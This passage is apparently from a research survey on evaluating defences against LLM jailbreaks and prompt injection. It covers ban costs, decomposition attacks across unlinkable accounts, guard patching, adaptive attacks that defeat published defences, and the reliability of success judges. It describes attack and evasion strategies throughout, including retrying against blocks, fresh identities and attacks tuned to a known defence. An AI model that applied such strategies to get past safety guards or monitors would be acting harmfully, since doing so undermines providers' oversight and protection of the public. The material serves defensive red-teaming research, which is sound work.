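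A ban adds the price of a new account to the cost of the search. Suppose a search sets off *F* flags, the provider bans an account after *b* flags, and a new account costs *c*. The attacker then spends about

$$c\times\frac{F}{b}$$

on accounts. With 300,000 flags, a ban after every 10 flags and accounts at $1 each, the bill is $30,000. Davies and colleagues paid only a few hundred dollars for the queries in each of their searches, using accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, so in this example the accounts would cost the attacker far more than the queries.

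The provider can raise the attacker's bill by banning accounts sooner, but this also affects honest users. If a guard wrongly flags 2% of a biologist's queries, the biologist will reach ten flags after about 500 queries. Requiring a phone number or a payment card raises *c* instead, but it takes away some privacy and makes access harder for people who don't have one.

An attacker can also learn from bans, because an account that closes immediately after a particular query reveals which query set off the detector. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before banning the user, which makes the cause harder to identify. The delay gives the attacker a few extra queries, so it makes more sense if a guard is still blocking harmful prompts.

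Testers often need accounts that the provider won't ban, since a test would otherwise stop after a few minutes. They can still estimate the effect of bans by recording every flag and working out afterwards when the provider would have banned each account. They could then report, for example, that an attack succeeded after 40,000 queries and would have used up 900 accounts. This is more informative than the number of queries alone, though a real attacker might behave differently to avoid bans.

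### When accounts cannot be linked

Making accounts more expensive may be especially important against attackers who split a task into pieces. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who send each piece from a new identity that the provider cannot connect to the others. Legitimate users also ask for each of these pieces, so the content of a request doesn't reveal the attacker.

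An attack split across several requests is hard to stop when each request looks legitimate. The study's 91 tasks need about four requests each. Suppose a monitor cannot tell an attacker's requests from legitimate ones, and may block no more than 1% of the legitimate ones. It can then block only about 1% of the attacker's. The chance that all four requests get through at the first attempt is 0.99<sup>4</sup>, or 96%. If the attacker can retry each blocked request once, the chance rises to more than 99.9%.

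Sun and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. If legitimate users return under accounts that the provider recognises, while the attacker keeps using new ones, a monitor can treat a new account as a warning sign. This works against an attacker who follows a fixed plan, but fails against one who can retry and learn from what the system blocks. For any small limit on wrongly blocked requests, that attacker's success rate approaches 100% as the number of retries grows.

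In their experiments, ten defences either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many legitimate requests, including one that had exact information about which piece of a task each request would provide. An attacker that learned only from "allow" and "block" decisions succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that kept to a fixed approach.

The result doesn't apply directly to a jailbreak search. A search has to keep asking for harmful content in some form, so its prompts differ from legitimate ones in ways a monitor could detect, even when every account is new. But a provider worried about both kinds of attack cannot rely on content alone. Sun and colleagues conclude that it needs reliable ways to link identities, a real cost for creating new ones, or some control over how people use the answers.

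### Patching from a few examples

A provider that finds a successful jailbreak can also train its guard to block similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well this works when the provider has seen very few examples. They used six attack methods, including PAIR, and gave the defence as little as one successful prompt from each. The best approach worked as follows:

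1. A language model reads the successful prompt and summarises its strategy.
2. The same model writes about 1,000 new prompts that use the strategy for other harmful requests.
3. The developers retrain an input guard on these prompts, together with ordinary harmless ones.
4. They adjust the guard's threshold to keep its overall refusal rate about the same as before.

After one example of each method, the patched guard cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold for new prompts using the same methods and more than 15-fold for unseen variations. These variations included translating words, changing the story around a request and using a different code. Generating more prompts from each example helped a lot, but using a more capable model to write them helped less.

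Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules to block each attack. The rules worked well against the original attacks but noticeably worse against the variations. A test that only replays the reported jailbreak could therefore fail to distinguish a good patch from a poor one.

The guard refused only slightly more harmless queries after retraining. But the researchers measured this on chatbot conversations already filtered to remove inappropriate content, so the result provides little evidence about how the guard handles legitimate questions on sensitive subjects. The attacks also came from a prepared set, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the retrained guard would withstand a new search for jailbreaks.

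This approach depends on noticing the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a provider can recognise harmful replies after sending them, when there is more time to check. A stateful monitor could help by flagging searches that seem to have succeeded. People may still have to do part of the work. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard that the technology company Sangfor keeps updating in this way. Language models write and check the new training examples, but a human team first confirms each new jailbreak technique, because the techniques vary too much for reliable automatic detection.

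Guards that nobody updates can miss many newer attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on three attacks that disguise requests in different ways. Llama Guard detected 50% of the requests disguised by one attack, 20% by another and 12% by the third.

How quickly a defender must patch depends on the attacker's goal. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against weapons misuse, says that changes to the guards can often take 1 to 10 days and that deeper problems may need weeks or months. The company expects that an attacker without expert knowledge would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months to build such a weapon, so a patch after ten days could interrupt the project. The patch would come too late if the attacker needed only a few answers, and Anthropic accepts that its protection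 is weaker in that case.

To find jailbreaks, Anthropic checks past conversations with more powerful classifiers than it can run in real time. It also pays outside researchers for reports and hires companies to watch public forums and black markets. An evaluator could test this part of the system by using a known jailbreak at an agreed time, without telling the staff who handle reports, and measuring how long they take to notice and block it.

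The classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 after the Amazon researchers' report shows that a quick response can inconvenience ordinary programmers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier was ready within about three weeks of the model's release, but it flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The jailbreak it was built to stop gave attackers very little, because in Anthropic's tests several less capable models could also find the software vulnerabilities that the jailbreak got the model to identify.

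The company has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. It promises to start adding preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Such scores could help a provider decide when a fast patch is worth the extra false positives.

### What providers report about enforcement

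Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. An earlier edition reports 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 for the first half of that year.

The number of bans therefore grew almost eightfold in six months, but this doesn't mean that jailbreaking did. The total covers every kind of violation, and Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country among the reasons for a ban. The company does not say how many bans involved jailbreaks, or how many accounts belonged to the same person, and one attacker who loses 1,000 accounts adds 1,000 to the total.

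Appeals give a rough idea of how often the bans are wrong. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher, because some people who lose an account unfairly will switch to another provider instead of appealing. This share is also not comparable with an FPR, which is the share of legitimate queries or users that a defence blocks. Calculating an FPR for bans would require the number of legitimate users, which Anthropic does not give.

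OpenAI mostly publishes case studies. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some behind scams, influence operations and malicious cyber activity. These cases show that investigators can connect accounts that belong to the same operation, sometimes with outside help, such as the WhatsApp lead that began the investigation in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that some operations use several companies' models, so no single provider's records would contain all of their activity.

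An evaluator cannot tell from any of this how quickly a provider would stop a jailbreak search. They would need to know how many flags an account collects before a ban, how many queries an attacker can send in that time, and how often the provider links a banned user's next account to the previous one. A provider could share these figures with a trusted tester without publishing them.

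## Testing with an attacker that knows the defence

A defence often does well in its first test because the attacks were written before the defence existed. They depend on the target behaving as it did when they were written, for example by reading each prompt exactly as sent. A defence that changes this behaviour stops those attacks but may leave the underlying weakness in place, which an attacker who knows about the change can still exploit. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that a fixed benchmark measures resistance to a known set of attacks, but that people read the score as resistance to attackers.

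An adaptive evaluation uses an attack designed or trained against the particular defence. Some papers use "adaptive" more loosely. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) counts PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo as adaptive when they attack the defended model. Both attacks change their prompts based on the model's replies, but they search in much the same way whatever the defence. A defence that happens to block them could still be easy to beat with an attack designed against it.

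An attack designed for a specific defence can still be too weak to test it properly. JBShield is a detector that checks a model's internal activity for separate signals of harmful content and jailbreak attempts. Its developers modified a standard gradient-based attack to evade it and reported a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a better attack of the same general type, which succeeded 46% of the time on average and 53% in its best setting. Both attacks took account of how JBShield works, so knowing that an attack is "adaptive" is not enough to judge whether its result can be trusted.

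### Three levels of knowledge

Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, give a useful way to describe what an attacker knows. Their defence inserts punctuation into each prompt before the target reads it, following a rule that an automated search has learned. They distinguish three attackers:

- A defence-unaware attacker prepares jailbreaks against the bare model and doesn't know that a defence exists.
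- A defence-aware attacker knows that something is defending the prompts, but not the exact rule.
- A rule-aware attacker knows the exact rule and can optimise an attack against the whole defended system.

Reš and colleagues tested only the first attacker, using 22 kinds of prepared attack on 33 open models. The defence cut the share of replies that scored 8 or more out of 10 for harmful compliance from 49.8% to 26.9%, and barely changed the average score for answers to harmless questions. The researchers consider the second attacker realistic but did not test one, and they say they do not claim robustness against the third. They have good reason to be cautious, because the defence did worst against an attack based on random search, which still had a median score of 8 with the defence in place. A rule-aware attacker could run that kind of search against the defended system.

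An evaluator should record what access an attacker has to the defended system separately from what it knows about the defence. The unaware attacker in this test finished its prompts before any were run on the defended system. Someone who runs PAIR against a finished product may know just as little about the defence, but reads the system's replies and can adjust to them.

Attackers at the middle level can also differ widely in how much they know. In *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026), the attacker knows which components the defence has, but not their private instructions or the messages they exchange. That is far more than knowing that some defence exists, so a report should state exactly what information the attacker received. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) compares attackers with different amounts of information, from an outsider who sees only the replies to a fully informed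 insider.

### Twelve defences tested again

The best-known adaptive evaluation of language-model defences is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They attacked 12 published defences, most of whose developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Two of the defences, RPO and circuit breaking, are designed to stop jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

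| Type of defence | Defences | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO | 95% to 99% ASR |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit breaking, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% ASR |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% to 94% ASR |
| Check that depends on a secret | MELON | 95% ASR |
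| Check that depends on a secret | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The figures come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The clearest before-and-after comparison is for MetaSecAlign, because its reported 2% and the new 96% were both measured on AgentDojo.

Nasr and colleagues used four types of attack: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and manual attacks by people. They chose whichever they thought most likely to work against each defence. The search could send up to 800 queries for each scenario, although it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The reinforcement-learning attack had 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case.

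Most of the defences barely delayed the search. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful searches took a median of 13 queries without a defence and 14 to 46 with a defence. But the search received the detectors' confidence scores, which a customer would not normally see. An attacker who saw only "blocked" or "allowed" might have needed more queries.

Results for undefended models show that a fixed attack can miss a model's vulnerabilities. AgentDojo's fixed attack had a 0% ASR against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, while the search succeeded on 75% of scenarios. A developer who used the fixed attack to test a useless defence on this model would also have measured a 0% ASR.

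Results from the undefended model are also the right baseline for results from adaptive attacks. PIGuard cut the search attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting, which marks part of the prompt to help the model distinguish trusted from untrusted text, did not help on Gemini but cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. Their results support the conclusion that none of the 12 defences is robust, but some did reduce the attack's success rate within the budget.

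The study did not test fixed refusals, deceptive responses or monitors that work across accounts, but the two jailbreak defences it did test did no better than the rest. RPO failed 98% of the time. Circuit breaking, one of the defences to which Simko and colleagues added honeypot training, failed every time.

### People and trained attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge. The organisers did not tell them that some targets had defences, but the participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use as it responded to each attempt.

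People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each one, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them could try each scenario but the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, only the best beat the search, with 75%.

Automated attackers have since improved. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models by having it practise against them on a very large scale. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, it found more working attacks than the human competitors had. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that the model would not find. An evaluator without a comparable model should still include skilled human attackers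 and tell them about the defence.

The same paper has some of the better evidence that feedback itself helps an attacker. Wallace and colleagues gave one attacker model the same number of calls in two versions of a test. In the first it made independent attempts, and in the second it could see the results of its earlier ones. It succeeded more often in the second, and the gap grew with the number of calls. The task was to make a model break its developer's instructions, and the feedback could include token probabilities and a judge's comments, so the result doesn't show how much an attacker would learn from the text of a refusal.

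### Defining harm and enforcing the definition

A jailbreak may get past a defence because the definition of harm is too vague to cover the reply, or because the defence fails to prevent something the definition clearly forbids. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, separated these two causes by using an unambiguous definition, under which a reply is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple".

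Kim and colleagues trained three small open models, now several generations old, never to write the word "purple". The best training method worked on every ordinary test question, including questions about mixing red and blue. The researchers then used full access to the models to optimise attacks against them, and the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

They next tested stronger defences, first against attacks designed without them in mind and then against attacks adapted to them. The table shows how often the models avoided the word, with ranges across the three models.

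| Defence | Earlier attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on examples of the attack | 100% | 0% to 9% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | Nearly 100% | 10% to 38% |
| Blocking prompts with high perplexity | 100% | 0% to 24% |

The training and the filters worked on the prompts their designers had in mind, but not on prompts designed with knowledge of the defence. A vague definition cannot explain these failures. The perplexity filter scored whole prompts, so its failure does not show that a filter scoring short stretches separately would also fail.

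The further training did make the attack require more computation. On one model, the search took about 23 times as many steps as it had before any of the training. A tester who kept the original step limit would have concluded that the defence worked.

Searching each reply for the word "purple" and blocking any match solves the Purple Problem completely. Output guards also check replies, which gives them an advantage over defences that check only the prompt, because harmful replies are what they have to prevent. But a program can't search for harm the way it can search for a word. The guard has to estimate it, which brings back the problem of defining harm. When Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier as an output filter on an ordinary reading-comprehension test, it rejected 64% of one model's answers.

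When a harmful reply gets past the guard, an evaluator can look for the cause by showing the guard the same reply in plain text. If the guard still classifies it as safe, the developer needs a better definition of harmful content. If the guard classifies it as harmful, the definition is adequate and the enforcement failed.

### How much of the gap is adaptation?

*FORK*, the study of what a guardrail's refusals should contain, also found a wide gap between the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks. It tested two frontier agents without a guardrail, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 0.1% and 0.2% of the time, respectively. In FORK-World, the study's own benchmark, the attacker adapted to what it saw and succeeded in 66.3% and 73.9% of scenarios.

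These tests differ in more than adaptation. The FORK-World attacker can also rewrite the user's messages, and it gets five attempts instead of one. Many of the scenarios come from AgentDojo, but some are from other benchmarks.

Simple arithmetic shows that repetition alone cannot explain the gap. Five independent attempts with a 0.2% chance of success would succeed only about 1% of the time. Working in the other direction, a 73.9% success rate over five independent attempts implies a rate for each attempt of

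$$1-(1-0.739)^{1/5}\approx 0.24$$

or 24%. The attempts were not independent, because the attacker carried lessons from one to the next, but the estimate suggests that a single attempt in FORK-World was far more dangerous than AgentDojo's fixed attack.

Access to the user's message may explain much of the rest. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 with an adaptive attacker that could change only material from third parties, such as one tool result, and fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. The comparison with 24% is rough, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against this attacker and the scenarios were different. Still, the result shows that an adaptive attacker does not always get a high success rate against a recent model.

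To separate the causes, an evaluator could start with the fixed attack and change one thing at a time, first allowing five attempts, then letting the attacker write to the extra channel, and then letting it adapt. The order could affect how much each change seems to matter, so it would help to also test the adaptive attacker with one attempt and no extra channel.

The gap also changes how useful a defence appears. TS-Guard, a guardrail that checks each proposed use of a tool, cut the attack success rate against a weaker agent from 32.7% to 5.3% on AgentDojo, a relative reduction of 84%. In FORK-World it cut the rate from 95.0% to 54.6%, a relative reduction of 43%.

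### A checklist for each defence

Every defence relies on an assumption about the attacker. The test must challenge that assumption, and the evaluator must be able to tell whether it did. The table lists the main assumption behind each kind of defence and one sign that the test did not challenge it.

| Defence | Assumption to challenge | Sign that the test was too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | New attacks will resemble those used in training | Every test attack belongs to a family used in training |
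| Fixed refusals and hidden signals | The attacker needs the missing information | No attack in the test can work without it |
| Explanatory refusals | The explanation will not help an attacker | The attacker model never receives the explanation |
| Deceptive responses | The attacker will accept an apparent success | The search stops at the first apparent success |
| Perplexity filters and random changes to prompts | Jailbreaks look strange or break easily | The tester found the prompts with the defence switched off |
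| Stateless guards | A harmful exchange looks harmful when read alone | Success is still rising when the query budget runs out |
| Stateful monitors | An attacker's queries have something in common | The attack makes no attempt to account for the monitor |
| Rate limits and bans | New accounts are expensive or hard to get | The result leaves out the number of accounts needed |

The stateful monitor in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* stopped nearly all standard searches but failed against searches adapted to it. Brown and colleagues reduced the risk of such a failure by letting a fully informed red team attack their monitor during development.

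Some warning signs apply to every defence. If an attack cannot break the undefended system within the same budget, its failure against the defended system is not evidence that the defence works. If extra information about the defence does not help an attacker at all, the attacker may not be using it.

An adapted attack should also do at least as well as the attack it replaces, because an informed attacker can always go back to the old one. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against fixed rules. Progent cut the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack written by hand succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Because the adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard ones, its low success rate is little evidence that the defence is strong, though it may well be. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that they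 tested one attack template on a weak model and that an optimised attack might do better.

A tester can check an attack by weakening the defence. For example, the tester might remove one topic from a guard's list of forbidden content, or raise the score at which the guard blocks a prompt. If the attack does no better against the weakened version, it probably could not have found a similar flaw in the real defence.

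It also helps to run several attacks and focus on the most successful one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests its defence with six adaptive attacks and reports the highest success rate among them. If it reported the average, a developer could make the defence look stronger by adding weak attacks to the test.

Developers know where their own defences are likely to be weak, and Nasr and colleagues urge them to spend time attacking them. But developers have little to gain from succeeding. The developers of JBShield did attack their own defence, as did those of two image-attack detectors that other researchers later broke. Derya and Sunar likewise had little to gain from breaking the detector they propose as a replacement for JBShield. Their best attack on it, with full knowledge of the defence, succeeded 7% of the time and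 took 13 times as much computation. This is promising, but outsiders should now try to improve on the attack.

### Is a fully informed attacker realistic?

One objection to testing with an attacker that knows the defence is that it may exaggerate the danger. Real attackers rarely know a defence's exact rule, and a provider can keep its guard's weights and instructions private.

But attackers can succeed much of the time without knowing how a defence works. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs an agent a second time with a hidden task and looks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time with full information. Searching against the defended system therefore added 53 points, and knowing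 how the defence worked added another 19. The people who beat every challenge in the competition had not heard about the defences either.

Attackers can also work out a rule by experiment, and one who does can tell everyone else. The tester usually has a few weeks, while attackers have as long as the product is in use. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for example, took months to develop. One reason to tell the tester how a defence works is that a patient attacker has time to find out and the tester may not.

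A defence can become useless once an attacker knows how it works. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested a detector called SENTINEL, which looks for suspicious wording in the notes that an AI agent keeps for itself. On every model tested, an attacker model that was given a list of what SENTINEL flags succeeded as often as it did with no defence. The paper's own defence ignores the wording and checks whether the agent took the steps that its notes describe. The attacks never succeeded against it. A jailbreak guard has no comparable record of actions to check, because the harm is in the answer itself.

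The objection is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Many of the most damaging attacks on small open models use gradients, which customers of a closed model cannot compute. A defence may also depend on a secret that is easy to replace, such as a new random choice for each query. In a fair test, the attacker knows how the system makes that choice but not the result, as cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the cipher but not the key. If a secret would take months to replace, such as a guard's weights, the tester should plan for it to leak.

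Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored how much effort an attack takes, because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all. A provider also needs to know how hard it is to break, because a defence can be good at stopping less skilled attackers even if an expert with full knowledge can beat it.

Evaluators learn the most by starting with an attacker who knows everything about the defence. If a strong attack fails with full knowledge, attackers who know less will probably fail too. If it succeeds, the evaluator can take information away and see how far the success rate falls. Suppose a guard lets through 5% of attacks from people who don't know its rule and 90% from people who do. The guard is useful, but most of its protection would disappear if the rule leaked, so the provider should find out how quickly it could change the rule.

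## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Papers on jailbreaks use "success" for at least four different events: the guard let the prompt through, the model did not refuse, the reply looked harmful, or the reply gave real help. The same attempt can count as a success under some of these definitions and a failure under others.

Suppose a test forbids a model from explaining how to open a toy safe with the combination 17-4-32. An attack disguises the request, the guard allows the prompt, and the model confidently gives the wrong combination, 4-17-32.

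| Event | Did it happen? | How the evaluator can tell |
|---|---|---|
| The guard let the prompt through | Yes | Check the guard's log |
| The model did not refuse | Yes | Read the reply |
| The reply looks harmful | Yes | Compare the reply with the forbidden request |
| The reply gives real help | No | Try the combination |

If 100 attempts all ended this way, an evaluator who tried the combinations would report an attack success rate of 0%, while any of the other definitions would give 100%. A judge can also make the opposite mistake and fail to recognise real help as harmful because it is written in dry technical language.

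Estimating an attack's danger to the public requires knowing whether the model's replies would help someone do harm, though a guard's developer may only need to know what gets past the guard. These two questions can be confused. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and found that the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

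### How the common judges work

The simplest judge is a program that searches for refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help", and counts any reply without one as a successful attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared this method with the majority view of three experts on 100 replies. The published error rates imply that the experts found 38 jailbreaks, while phrase matching reported 66, half of them wrongly. GPT-4, instructed to act as a judge, reported 36, three of them wrongly.

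Safety classifiers are models trained to label text. A general moderation classifier flags harmful content of any kind, whether or not it answers the request. The HarmBench classifier takes the reply and a description of the forbidden behaviour as input, and labels whether the reply is an example of that behaviour.

A rubric-based judge is a language model that rates a reply on several questions. StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues developed, asks whether the reply refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was. The last two ratings run from 1 to 5, and the software rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The final score is

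$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal always scores 0. A reply rated 4 for being specific and 5 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 1)/2, or about 0.88. The wrong combination for the toy safe could get a full score of 1, because it is specific and convincing and the judge cannot try it.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges' scores for 1,361 replies with the median score from five people. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and a positive bias means that the judge rated the attacks as more successful than the people did.

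| Judge | Average bias | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | +0.48 | 0.58 |
| PAIR's own judge | +0.15 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 |
| StrongREJECT with GPT-4o mini | +0.01 | 0.08 |

The moderation classifier scored harmless replies well, but its average error was 0.76 on replies that people considered at least partly harmful. Because most of the replies were harmless, the overall average error obscures this serious weakness.

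Expert reviewers can notice mistakes that these judges miss, but they are slow and expensive, and they can disagree with each other. When three people scored 50 replies for *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026), pairs of them agreed on success or failure 86% to 94% of the time. Asking a narrow question may reduce disagreement. The annotators for *JailMeter* (2026) decided only whether a reply completely answered the original request, and their agreement reached 0.86 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

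Even an expert may not know whether a dangerous procedure would work without trying it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and checked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

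$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

If a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 45% of those it answers after a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax, or proportional loss of accuracy, is 50%. PAIR and TAP sometimes had a high tax, up to 92% on mathematics, while an attack based on many example conversations had almost none. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also barely reduced Claude models' capabilities. Because the tax varies so much between attacks, an evaluator cannot assume the same loss for every jailbreak.

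### How often judges disagree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies from 2023 and 2024 models. The most accurate was JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, compared with 89.5% and 93.0% for StrongREJECT. JADES's developers had created one of the sets, but JADES was also the most accurate on the other.

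When most attacks fail, accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. Only 73 of the 330 replies in Mu's second set were real jailbreaks, so a judge that never reported a success would have been right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, was right 85.5% of the time on the same replies. Its other scores imply that it reported 85 jailbreaks, of which 30 were false, and missed 18 real ones. Its total of 85 was close to the true 73 only because many of these errors cancelled out.

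*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) was much more pessimistic, finding that judges did only slightly better than chance. The choice of replies probably explains much of the difference. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels, but only for replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. People considered 1,437 of these replies (22%) harmful. (The paper says that 22% were harmless, but its counts and its description of the ratings indicate that 22% were harmful.) The near-chance result came from a balanced selection of these difficult cases, so it doesn't mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies. The result still means that adding another judge may not remove the first one's mistakes.

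Even a good judge can be wrong about most of the successes it reports if real successes are rare. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench classifier on 596 replies, of which about 45% were harmful. It caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless replies. If a strong defence left only 5% of replies harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would correctly flag about 49 of every 1,000 replies and wrongly flag about 150.

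Long searches make the problem worse, because one false alarm is enough to count as a success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, an attack that makes 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly appear to succeed. *Escaping Alignment* includes a human audit of a Best-of-N run of this length. Only 14% of the replies flagged by the Granite judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench judge. On the 20 hardest requests, people found harm in 2 of the 97 replies that Granite alone had flagged. But HarmBench missed more harmful replies, flagging only 30% of those that at least one judge caught, while Granite flagged 85%.

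Gao recommends multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't restore the harmful replies that the judge missed. Correcting for both also requires the judge's recall, the share of harmful replies that it flags:

$$\text{harmful share}=\text{flagged share}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

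One small model that Gao used as a judge had a precision of 94% and a recall of 17%. If it flagged 10% of replies, correcting for precision alone would put the share of harmful replies at 9.4%, while correcting for recall as well would put it at 54%. Both measures must come from the test itself, because precision changes with the share of harmful replies. The formula applies to individual replies, so when an attack makes many attempts at each request, it is safer to have people check the flagged replies for each request.

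A judge may also react more to the tone of a reply than to its content. Gao added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. Three small language models used as judges then reversed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier reversed only 0.4%. Stronger models with better instructions might resist this. An evaluator should still check for it, since a target that apologises before complying could otherwise look safe.

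### Why the attack needs a separate judge

A search selects for its judge's mistakes as well as for real jailbreaks, so Mazeika and colleagues advise against using the same judge to count successes. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the panel of five AI models rechecked the successes that the attack's scorer had flagged. The share the panel confirmed ranged from 15.5% for PAIR on Opus 4.8 to 93.8% for TAP on Fable 5.1. The scorer's verdicts alone would have put PAIR's success rate on Opus 4.8 at about 49%, compared with 7.7% after the panel's check.

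Gemini 3.8 Flash judged 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four models on the panel judged between 58% and 67% harmful. Because a success needed four votes, a reply that Gemini judged harmless counted only if all the others judged it harmful. The panel was also not fully independent of the attack, since Qwen models scored TAP's attempts and another Qwen model had a vote. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously with each other but disagreed with people, so a panel cannot replace a human check.

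A separate judge is especially important for testing deceptive responses, which are designed to fool the attack's judge. But they may also fool the evaluator's judge. In a test by Simko and colleagues, the WildGuard classifier flagged 94.9% of harmless imitations and 92.3% of harmful replies. People rated the imitations 1.50 out of 4 for usability, compared with 3.38 for the harmful replies.

### Which layer stopped the attack

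A published success rate normally doesn't distinguish between requests the guard blocked and requests the model itself refused. The August 2026 study *0%, 45%, or 99%* separated the two by using WildGuard as an input guard in front of two open models. Each test used 100 harmful requests.

| What the guard read | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
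| The disguised prompt that the attacker sent | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% came from an error in the test harness, the software that runs the evaluation. It had given the guard the original request from the benchmark, but a guard in a real product would see only the disguised prompt. With the original request, the guard appeared to cut one attack's success rate on one model from 57% to 1%, but with the disguised prompt it cut the rate only to 48%.

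The researchers traced the error to released code that stored only one version of each prompt, with no way to tell the attacker's text from the benchmark's. A widely used benchmark creates a similar risk by storing both versions together without marking which is which. The researchers did not show that this had distorted any other published result. An evaluator can guard against this confusion by saving the exact text that each component receives and comparing it with what the attacker sent.

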